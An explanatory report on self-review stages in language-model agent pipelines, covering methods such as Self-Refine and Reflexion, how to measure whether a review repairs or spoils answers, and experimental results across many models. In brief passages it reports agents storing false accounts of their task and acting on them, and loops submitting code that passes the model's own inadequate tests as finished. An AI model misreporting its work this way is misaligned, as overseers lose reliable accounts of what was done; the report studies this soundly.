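# Reflection stages in LLM agent pipelines: does self-review correct a first judgement or reinforce it?

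## What is a reflection stage in an agent pipeline?

A reflection stage, or review step, is a point in an AI system where a language model examines its own earlier output and then keeps it, changes it or comments on it. Developers build these steps into coding assistants, research tools and office software, hoping to catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. A review may catch them, but it may also make a correct result wrong or confirm whatever the model wrote the first time.

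### Models, messages and agents

A large language model is a program that receives a text, the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can draw only on what training left in its parameters and on this text, which must fit in a limited space called the context. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function without memory, so if a second call is to build on the first, the second prompt has to contain the first result. A model that reviews its own answer therefore reads it in a prompt where some program has pasted it, with no memory of having given it.

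Chat models receive the prompt as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, defines the roles by where a message comes from. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever builds the application, though many other companies use the system role for both. User messages contain the end user's input, assistant messages contain the model's output, and tool messages contain the output of a program such as a search engine. Because the application sets these labels, a developer can send an "assistant" message that the model never wrote or show the model its own work in a user message, and experimenters do both.

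An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It requests an action, reads the result and requests the next one until it finishes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, which direct their own steps, from workflows, in which a programmer sets the order of the calls in advance. In this report, "pipeline" covers both, as long as the output of one model call feeds a later step. The harness is the ordinary code that writes the prompts, runs the tools and passes text between steps.

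### One review from start to finish

Suppose a company has an agent that approves or rejects expense claims. Its instructions allow up to €50 per person for a meal with clients. An employee submits a restaurant bill for €180 and names three clients as guests. The agent's first answer is to reject the claim because €180 exceeds the limit. That is wrong, because the bill covers four people, including the employee, at €45 each.

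The harness now makes a second call. Its prompt contains the policy, the claim, the first answer and a request to check the decision for errors. In its critique, the model writes that the limit applies per person, the bill covers four people, and €45 is within the limit. It then changes its decision and approves the claim, and the pipeline uses this as the final answer.

The same call could have produced an equally fluent critique supporting the rejection, on the grounds that the bill is more than three times the limit and the policy is clear. The final answer would then have matched the first, with more argument behind it. If the first answer had been a correct approval, the critique might have included an imaginary defect in the receipt and turned the approval into a rejection.

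In this example the second call sees only the task and the first answer, so it is an unaided review. If the harness had also fetched the restaurant's booking for four, the review would have had outside evidence, meaning information the model did not produce itself. The difference matters because unaided review often fails to correct errors. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on AI agents that do research, advises against relying on it alone.

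The harness must also put the first answer somewhere in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compare three placements. The model can decide on the claim and rate its decision in a single response, or give the decision in one assistant message and rate it in the next. The harness can also open a fresh context, a new conversation where it puts the decision in a user message for the model to rate, without the exchange that led to it.

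### What a review produces

Some reviews produce a better version of the answer. The standard example is Self-Refine, a 2023 method that uses a single model and needs no extra training. The model writes an output, gives feedback on it in response to a second prompt, and uses that feedback to rewrite it in response to a third. The harness repeats the feedback and rewriting steps until a stopping rule is met. Each version replaces the one before, so the method does not explore alternatives side by side.

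According to van Duijn and colleagues, the gains first reported for Self-Refine were large on tasks such as writing dialogue replies, making code more efficient, and generating text under constraints. Outputs in these tasks can improve by degrees, but an expense decision is either right or wrong, so a method that improves drafts may not be good at correcting wrong decisions.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng did much to popularize the cycle of criticism and rewriting among developers. In a 2024 letter to readers, *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection*, he named it as one of four design patterns for agents, alongside tool use, planning and collaboration between several agents. His sample prompt includes the model's own code and a request for constructive criticism of its correctness, style and efficiency. Ng argued from experience, saying that he had seen surprising gains and that reflection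 had much improved his applications "in a few cases". He also suggested giving the reviewer tools, such as unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the expected results) or a web search. The pattern was routine by 2026, when Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* listed the "evaluator-optimizer" loop, in which one agent drafts and another assesses, among three patterns that cover most of what its customers run in production.

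A review can instead produce a lesson for the next attempt. This is the idea of Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. Their loop runs as follows:

1. An actor, which is a language model with access to the task, makes an attempt. The harness keeps the record of its actions and their results.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, often as plain success or failure.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the record, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
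4. The harness stores that account, resets the task and starts the actor again with the stored lessons in its prompt. It usually keeps between one and three of them.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the allotted trials run out. In one worked example from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also is, but then goes to desk 2 and tries to turn on a lamp that isn't there. The agent then writes in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second trial, it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug and turns on the lamp.

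Reflexion's loop receives a signal that the attempt failed, whereas in Self-Refine the model has to judge from the draft alone whether anything needs fixing. The quality of Reflexion's signal depends on the task. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one, so the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong and a review could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. In ALFWorld, a simple rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests and the harness ran them.

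With the ALFWorld rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 successive trials, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent without reflections. That agent could also retry after a failure, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gap. On HotPotQA, the main reported gain was 20 points. The table gives some of Shinn and colleagues' results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

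| Task | Failure signal | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, with Wikipedia search | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python programming | The model's own tests, executed | 80% | 91% |
| MBPP, Python programming | The model's own tests, executed | 80% | 77% |
| HumanEval in the language Rust, 50 hardest problems | The model's own tests, executed | 60% | 68% |

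The drop on MBPP occurred because about 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and the loop submitted those programs as finished. Shinn and colleagues also tested the method's components separately on the Rust problems. With tests but no written reflection, accuracy stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%, which they attributed to the agent being unable to tell whether its program already worked and so continuing to make harmful edits. The eight-point drop represents only four of 50 programs, so it is weak evidence, but it was an early sign that the test results accounted for much of reflection's first well-known success. The method also did not help StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, which stayed at 26% on HumanEval. The lessons an agent stores can also be false. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026)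 found Reflexion agents storing false accounts of their task and acting on them trial after trial.

A review may also only approve or block the work, without changing it. Khullar and colleagues cite coding agents that review their own pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) and assistants that judge whether an action they have proposed is safe to carry out. In the expense system, this would be a final check that a payment complies with the policy before the money leaves the account. If the review were too lenient, a payment that breaks the policy would go through, whereas a lenient critique in Self-Refine would only miss an improvement.

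Newer agents combine these outputs. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the reviewer returns either "continue" or "rollback", and notes that stay in memory after the agent returns to an earlier state. The reviewer is instructed to separate what the agent observed from what it only reasoned, to keep guesses out of the notes.

Finally, a review can take place inside a single answer. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often go back over it as they write. According to van Duijn and colleagues, this behaviour emerged in DeepSeek-R1 during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs, without any outside loop to prompt it. Because no separate call marks where such a review begins, researchers need a rule for finding it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as reflection only if it explicitly refers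 to the model's own reasoning and checks, criticises or proposes to revise it, with phrases like "Let me reconsider", so further calculation does not qualify. *First Try Matters* (2025) instead compares the first candidate answer in the chain with the final answer. If the expense agent first works out a rejection, then writes that the limit applies per person and ends with an approval, the rejection is its first answer, even though no user sees it.

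### Two rival expectations

One argument for review is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A model also writes its answer from beginning to end and cannot go back and delete an early sentence, but a reviewing model has the whole text to work from. Anthropic argues that generation and evaluation are different tasks and that separating them lets each agent specialise, though when both agents run on the same model, the specialisation comes from their prompts. *PIVOT* (2026) adds that in longer tasks an agent can develop "tunnel vision" and continue with its original plan after early results have shown that it will not work. The paper proposes having the model answer a short set of questions after each tool call.

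The opposing view is that the same model makes both judgements, with the same parameters and gaps in its knowledge, and sees its own argument for the first answer when it makes the second. Van Duijn and colleagues raise an objection to asking a model for a better answer: why did it not give that answer in the first place? *WinSyn* (2026), for example, a pipeline that generates test questions for business software, uses different prompts and, where possible, separate calls for the generator and the critic to reduce the risk that a model endorses its own output. A fixed program decides whether to revise.

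A partial answer to the objection is that the second call has a different prompt and uses more computation, so it could reach a different result. Whether it corrects an error depends largely on the kind of error. If the expense agent correctly read the limit as per person but made a mistake dividing 180 by 4, a second look has a good chance of finding the mistake. If it took "€50 per person" to mean €50 for each employee who files a claim, the review will probably repeat that reading and defend the rejection at greater length. The same model could do both in one afternoon's claims, so finding out which happens more often requires counting. Anthropic advises developers to add a review loop only when they can measure the improvement.

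## How can one tell whether a review step helped?

Suppose the expense agent decides 80% of claims correctly before its review and 80% after it. The review may have changed nothing, or it may have corrected a hundred wrong decisions and reversed a hundred right ones. To find out, an experimenter has to score the first and final answers to every task by the same rule, then count how many changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

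### Four outcomes

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, studied debates among copies of a language model. To measure how often a copy changes its answer without debate, they gave five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy reconsidered its own answer without seeing the others, for a total of 5,200 unaided reviews.

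| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right first answer | 1,466 | 452 | 1,918 |
| Wrong first answer | 727 | 2,555 | 3,282 |
| Total | 2,193 | 3,007 | 5,200 |

Four rates describe what happened:

- The retention rate is the share of right first answers that are still right after review, here 1,466 of 1,918, or 76.4%.
- The corruption rate is the share of right first answers that are wrong after review, 452 of 1,918, or 23.6%. It always equals one minus the retention rate.
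- The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that are right after review, 727 of 3,282, or 22.2%.
- The flip rate is the share of all answers that change, for better or worse. Here it is 1,923 of 5,200, or 37.0%, which includes 744 changes from one wrong option to another.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced retention and repair as a pair of measures, calling them "confidence" and "critique". It found that prompts or worked examples that raised one tended to lower the other.

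The table works only for reviews that return an answer. A review that only approves or blocks a payment gives no second answer to score. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) therefore treats such reviews as classifiers and judges them by how often they pass bad work and how often they stop good work.

### Flips, confirmations and entrenched errors

GPT-4o received no new facts or counter-arguments in this experiment, yet it changed 37% of its answers, and 39% when Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the 1,923 changes on MMLU-Pro, 727 (38%) went from wrong to right, 452 went from right to wrong, and the rest made no difference to the score. Accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, from 36.9% to 42.2%.

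Both flip rates come from questions on which the copies had already disagreed, so they overstate how often GPT-4o changes its answers in general. When given a similar request to reconsider on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, it changed 16.7% of its answers. The rate also varies widely between models. On the MMLU-Pro questions where each model's own copies had disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

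Without the solo reviews as a control, the debate would have received too much credit. When the copies saw one another's answers, 2,436 answers changed, but 55% of those had also changed when the copy reconsidered alone.

Unchanged answers are just as ambiguous. GPT-4o kept 3,277 answers, of which 1,811 were wrong and 1,466 were right, so it confirmed errors more often than correct answers. Counts of confirmatory reflections, meaning reviews that leave the answer unchanged, also combine right and wrong answers.

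Entrenchment, the survival of a wrong first answer, should be measured separately, using only wrong first answers. Of its 3,282 wrong first answers, GPT-4o kept 55%, replaced 23% with a different wrong option and repaired 22%. Yes/no questions have no other wrong option, so the entrenchment rate is one minus the repair rate. The overall share of confirmed answers is a poor substitute, especially for accurate models. If a model gets 95% of questions right and its review confirms everything, 95% of the confirmations are correct even though every error has survived.

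A review can also entrench a wrong answer without changing it, if the model grows more confident in the answer or writes a longer defence of it. Detecting this requires measuring the model's confidence before and after the review. Zhang (2026) did this in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. In a substantial share of cases, the review lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer.

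### When repairs outweigh the damage

After a review, the right answers are those it kept and those it repaired. If A₀ is the accuracy of the first answers and A₁ the accuracy of the final ones, then

A₁ = A₀ × retention + (1 − A₀) × repair

With GPT-4o's rates from the table, this is 0.369 × 0.764 + 0.631 × 0.222 = 0.422, the accuracy that Hao and colleagues observed. The equation is bookkeeping and holds for any set of answers. Subtracting A₀ from both sides gives the net change:

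A₁ − A₀ = (1 − A₀) × repair − A₀ × corruption

A review therefore helps only if the repair rate divided by the corruption rate exceeds A₀ / (1 − A₀). Reitich points out that this threshold rises from 3 when 75% of first answers are right to 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a review that corrupts more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derived the same threshold and proposed it as a rule for deciding whether to keep revising.

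In two cases from Zhang's tests of 29 open models, review repaired 35% of the wrong answers, but accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other. Llama-3.1-8B initially got only 17.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, right. Review spoiled 19.1% of those right answers, but accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% on BoolQ, where review spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because there were 2,921 right answers to spoil and only 349 wrong ones to repair.

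A review step can correct some answers and spoil others while barely changing overall accuracy. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, criticised and revised its answers to multiple-choice reasoning problems. Accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%, but 26% of the answers switched between right and wrong, almost equally in each direction.

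Many papers report only accuracy before and after review, which is not enough to fill in the table. Reitich reworked figures from an early experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. The review spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. It could have repaired none and spoiled eight, or repaired all nine errors and spoiled 17, so the repair rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

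### Repeated rounds

A harness can also repeat the review, each time passing on the answer from the round before. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens if retention and repair stay the same in every round. The equation for one review then applies to each round in turn:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ × retention + (1 − Aₜ₋₁) × repair

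Here Aₜ is the accuracy after round t. Writing α for retention − repair shortens this to

Aₜ = α × Aₜ₋₁ + repair

At one level of accuracy, U, repairs and damage cancel and a further round changes nothing. Setting both Aₜ and Aₜ₋₁ equal to U and solving gives

U = repair / (1 − retention + repair)

Subtracting U from both sides of the shortened equation gives Aₜ − U = α × (Aₜ₋₁ − U), so every round multiplies the distance from U by α. After t rounds,

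Aₜ = U − αᵗ × (U − A₀)

A model is normally more likely to end with the right answer if it starts with it, so α lies between 0 and 1 and accuracy moves steadily towards U. Review therefore helps only if A₀ is below U. If A₀ is above U, accuracy falls towards U, which is then a lower bound rather than the upper bound Yang and colleagues call it.

Suppose the expense agent gets 800 of 1,000 claims right, and its review corrects 10% of the 200 errors, which is 20 claims. If the review also changes 5% of the right decisions to wrong ones, it adds 40 errors and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. If it changes only 1% of them, it adds eight errors and accuracy rises to 81.2%.

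| | Retention 0.95 | Retention 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one round | 0.78 | 0.812 |
| After five rounds | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Limit, U | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The break-even retention rate in this example is 97.5%. Stav and colleagues observed a real case above that rate. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 80.9% of a set of hard open-ended reasoning problems. Its review kept 99.5% of the right answers and corrected about 9% of the wrong ones, which raised accuracy to 82.3%.

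### Do the rates stay constant?

Yang and colleagues tested the theory by measuring the two rates in one round, plotting the curve those rates predicted, and comparing it with results from five rounds. The review prompt repeated the question. They used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and eight datasets, but ran only some of the 64 combinations. They judged the fit from plots, in which the predicted and measured curves were close. They also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to six values between 0 and 100% by choosing which first answers to feed back, and its accuracy ended at the same level each time. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", the same model's accuracy on GSM8K fell with each round because that wording pushed U below A₀.

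There is less evidence for constant rates, since Yang and colleagues checked them directly only for Llama3-8B. Their set-up also made constant rates more likely, because each round's prompt included the latest answer but none of the earlier ones, so the same question and answer always produced the same prompt. This is not the case for an agent that keeps its earlier reviews in its context.

The repair rate for the whole set can change from round to round even if the rate for each question stays constant. Suppose half of the expense agent's 200 errors are arithmetic slips, of which each round of review repairs 20%, and half are misreadings of the policy, which it never repairs. The first round repairs 20 of the 200 errors, or 10%. That leaves 80 slips and 100 misreadings, so the second round repairs 16 of 180, or 8.9%, and the rate keeps falling as the slips disappear. Even if the review never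 spoils a right answer, accuracy cannot pass 90%, because the misreadings remain, but the formula predicts that it will eventually reach 100%.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) found signs of such sorting when models repeatedly revised a text with exact feedback on what was still wrong. Among runs that had not succeeded after four revisions, those that kept producing the same output were less likely to succeed by the eighth. This held for 11 of 12 models in one panel. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that models differ in a similar way, with stronger ones making "deeper" errors that resist correction. If so, a repair rate measured on a weak model would overstate how often a strong one corrects its errors.

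Rates can also fail to carry over to a new mix of tasks. Reitich had a small model answer generated arithmetic problems, then answer them again after reading another model's solution. Rates from two batches predicted accuracy on a third with an average error of 0.8 points when all difficulty levels were equally common. When only one level counted, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. Reitich then chained this step to a check by a third model. For one group of problems, the combined rates of the two steps predicted a final accuracy 12 points too high. A limit calculated from one round is therefore only a rough forecast, though the table for that round still describes the answers in it.

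### Conditions for a fair test

A model may change its answer simply because it runs again. A re-sampling baseline accounts for this by having the model answer again without seeing its first answer, using as much compute as the review. Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o each GPQA-Diamond question three times in separate conversations, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. When they showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to answer again, only 8.8% of answers changed, and 16.7% did when they asked it to reconsider. Seeing its own answer, even without the reasoning behind it, seems to have made GPT-4o less likely to change it. The baseline also helps show whether a review entrenched an error, because the model might have repeated the error in a fresh conversation anyway.

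The tokens used for a review could instead generate more first answers, from which a program can pick the most common. On all 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, a single GPT-4o answer was right 75.1% of the time and used 700 tokens. A majority vote among the five first answers was right 76.2% of the time and used 3,500 tokens. When the copies reviewed the disputed questions before voting, the vote was right 77.4% of the time and used 4,469 tokens. The review thus added about one point, but for a strict comparison, the vote without review should also have included a sixth first answer, using the 969 extra tokens.

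A fair test of a review step needs a first answer that was a serious attempt. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed earlier research and found that many experiments favoured the review. If the first prompt is careless and the review prompt is careful, the review gets credit for instructions that the first prompt should have included. They criticise Self-Refine for weak first prompts, and other methods for using a search engine only during review, when it could have improved the first answer. Token limits can also favour the review. In one of Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, ran out of tokens in 650 of 1,319 first attempts, so some of its corrections may reflect the extra tokens it had during review.

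An oracle signal, with which the experimenter correctly tells the system whether its first answer is right, makes almost any review look good. If the loop stops whenever the answer is right, the review cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, so retention is 1 and, by the formula, accuracy climbs towards 100%. Even a program that guesses at random among four options repairs a quarter of its errors in each round, which takes it from 80% to 95% in five rounds. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's score rose from 191 to 195 when the procedure left right answers alone, but fell to 183 when it did not. Reflexion's gains on HotPotQA depended on the same kind of signal.

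The wording of the review instruction also affects the result. Zhang gave 11 models five review instructions for the same first answers to BoolQ questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. Strong encouragement to switch led to extra changes, which made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The prompt that Zhang calls neutral did the least harm, but it told models not to change an answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, so it favoured keeping the first answer. A fair test should use several wordings and report the results for each separately.

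Other material in the prompt can shift the rates too. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model.

The harness's rules for reading a reply can also produce or hide an effect. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, had 533 right answers both before and after review. The harness's prompt required a reply of KEEP or CHANGE, and the harness kept 432 first answers by default because the model's replies contained no usable decision. For the larger Olmo-3.1-32B, accuracy after review was 48.6% under a similar rule, but 26.8% when Zhang scored the answers the model actually wrote in its review.

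Small differences may be due to chance. Each question is answered both before and after the review, so only the answers that switched between right and wrong are relevant. McNemar's test, which Stav and colleagues use, checks whether the split between repaired and spoiled answers is more uneven than chance would plausibly produce. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31, a difference that chance could easily explain.

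That test does not account for variation between runs. Hao and colleagues' five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions, even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each condition ten times when they compared review with fresh answers. They reported the result as information gain, a measure based on how much more likely the right answer becomes.

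Finally, a test of self-review has to use work the reviewing model produced itself. Errors planted by the experimenter are convenient because their number and type are known in advance, but models react differently to errors depending on where they seem to come from. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models used more correcting words, such as "Wait" and "But", when an error appeared to come from outside than when it appeared in their own output. The difference was 179.5% on one set of maths problems and 73.6% on another. A repair rate measured on someone else's mistakes may therefore be far higher than the rate when a model reviews its own.

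## Does a model improve its answer when it reviews it with nothing new to go on?

Some of the best-known early gains from self-review came from experiments that used the correct answer to decide when to stop the review. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure with and without this stopping rule. The model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, then answered again with the feedback in its prompt, for up to two rounds. With the rule, a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the review when they matched. Without it, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

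The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge) and HotPotQA (this time without a Wikipedia search). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | Review that stops at the right answer | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
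| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases when the models had feedback on whether each answer was right, but fell in all six after two rounds of review without it. The largest gain with feedback, GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, is close to what guessing would achieve. Each question has five options, so randomly choosing an untried option after each wrong answer would correct half the errors in two rounds, on average, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

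The instructions may partly explain why GPT-3.5's accuracy fell so sharply on the same test when it reviewed its answers unaided. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often have some connection to the question, and Huang and colleagues think the request for a review made the model more likely to switch to another option. They tried three feedback prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy. The smallest drop was GPT-4 Turbo's on GSM8K, where one prompt lowered the score from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200.

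Huang and colleagues also showed that review can raise a score because the first prompt was weak. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write a text that includes a long list of given concepts. With the original prompts, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a more informative first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and review then took six more calls and lowered the score to 75.1.

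Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after surveying research published up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct its answers to general tasks using only feedback it had written itself. They think the obstacle is producing the feedback, because models revise well when the feedback is reliable. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, for example, the model can check each name separately. In Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, the model can check an answer with one line of arithmetic. They also pointed out that most experiments had used simple feedback prompts, which left room for better ones.

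### The same test for models and people

If a second look is useless without new facts, it should be useless for people too. Tao and colleagues tested this by putting models and people through the same two passes. In the first pass, each gave an answer and a comment of a sentence or two. In the second, they saw the same question with an earlier answer and comment, and could keep the answer or change it. There were three tasks:

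- Film ratings: read one of 908 film reviews and estimate the rating, from 1 to 10, that its writer gave the film. The score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances from the true rating, so lower is better.
- Mathematics: read one of 709 questions with an answer that may be wrong, and choose which of four lines of reasoning leads to that answer.
- Order of events: read a description of several events and answer a question about their timing. There were 250 of these, and another language model marked the free-form answers.

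The people were crowd workers without special expertise, about 10 to 15 for each task. The table shows the scores before and after review.

| | Film ratings (error) | Mathematics (% right) | Order of events (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
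| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People, on average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

People improved on all three tasks after review, while all five models got worse at film ratings and hardly changed on the other two. Tao and colleagues also compared review with re-sampling, in which the model generates a fresh answer, over ten runs. For film ratings, review gave worse results than re-sampling for every model. In mathematics, the two were statistically indistinguishable for four models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did two points worse with review. Tao and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent reflection is closer to generating the answer again.

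One exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the order of events, where it averaged 54.8% with unaided review and 53.0% with fresh answers. According to the paper's text, no model gained significantly, but this difference is significant in the paper's own statistical table (p = 0.002) and remains so after a correction for all 15 comparisons. The gain is small, at about four or five questions in 250.

Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, were tested only on the mathematics task, five times each. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. More rounds didn't help either. In tests of up to five rounds with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, almost all the change came in the first. Scores improved only when a model was given an answer from a stronger one.

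### How fair was the comparison?

People's first film ratings were worse than any model's, so they had more room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because in mathematics they started level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and still gained five points. The three best annotators also began the film task with an error of 1.602, about the same as the best model's, and reduced it to 1.205, though selecting the best annotators could exaggerate their improvement. A more serious limitation is that only the models had a re-sampling baseline. People may have improved at the task with practice, in which case they would also have done better on a fresh second attempt.

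The second prompt is a bigger problem. It presented the model's own first answer as the work of "another annotator", asked the model to agree or disagree, and added that agreement was not required. *Self-Correction Bench* found that models use more correcting words when an error seems to come from outside, so this prompt probably caused more changes than an ordinary self-review would.

Tao and colleagues also tested the film ratings with a neutral prompt, which told models to change a rating only if they could identify a specific error. The models made far fewer changes, and the harm shrank but did not disappear. Some of the harm in the table therefore came from an instruction that encouraged disagreement.

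The prompt also asked for a comment of one or two sentences, which gave four of the five models little space to work anything out during the second pass. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a brief second opinion adds nothing, but weaker evidence about step-by-step review.

### Can a review reduce uncertainty without new facts?

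Tao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for their results: without external information, a model that reads its own answer cannot become less uncertain about the correct one. In information theory, uncertainty is entropy, written H, the average number of bits needed to specify an answer given what is already known. Let x be the question, y the correct answer and ŷ the model's first answer. The model produced ŷ from x and its own random choices, so ŷ holds no evidence about y that x did not already provide:

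H(y | x, ŷ) = H(y | x)

The equation is correct, but it describes an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the question. For most mathematics problems, the question determines the answer, so H(y | x) is zero from the start. A model that gets such a problem wrong has the information it needs, but has not finished the computation or has made a mistake in it.

Suppose a model is asked to find two factors of 8,051. If it first answers 79 × 101, one multiplication gives 7,979 and shows that the answer is wrong. The same check would confirm 83 × 97. The reviewer has no new information about 8,051 in either case, but testing a proposed pair of factors is much easier than finding one.

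*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this distinction mathematically precise. Its example is an intercepted coded message that, by the classical definition, contains full information about the enemy's plans, although nobody can read it. The paper instead measures information by how much a reasoner with limited computing power can extract. By that measure, decoding the message can "create usable information", whereas in classical theory processing can never add information.

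The figures that Tao and colleagues report restate accuracy and error on a common scale, as they acknowledge, and are not ideal entropies. For the mathematics task, they estimate the model's chance of answering correctly from ten runs and express the change in bits. A rise from five right answers in ten to six is a gain of 0.26 bits. For film ratings, they use half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first error to the second, which gives about −0.18 bits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and +0.14 for people. The theoretical quantity in their argument, conditional mutual information, can never be negative, but many of their measurements are, so the equation sets no limit on what they measured.

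Their own experiment also contains a counterexample, because the people in it received nothing new between passes and still improved. The absence of outside information cannot explain the difference between the people and the models, since it was the same for both.

Some direct evidence suggests that models can improve their answers without new information. In *Self-Correction Bench*, adding a word such as "But" or "However" after an error led models to correct mistakes they otherwise left uncorrected. Such a word adds no information about the problem, so its effect must come from the further reasoning it prompts.

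*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated unaided reviews settle into a stable state as the model becomes less uncertain. Uncertainty here measures how widely the model's possible answers are spread, and that spread can narrow to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

### Results from newer models

If unaided review works by giving the model more computation, it should help most where an answer is hard to find and easy to check. Stav and colleagues' tests fit this prediction. One of their tasks was satisfiability (SAT), which involves finding true or false values for variables so that a list of logical conditions is all met. Finding the values can take a long search, but checking a proposed answer only requires going down the list.

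Review raised the SAT scores of all five models. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not change any right answers to wrong ones. On average, review removed about two-thirds of the errors.

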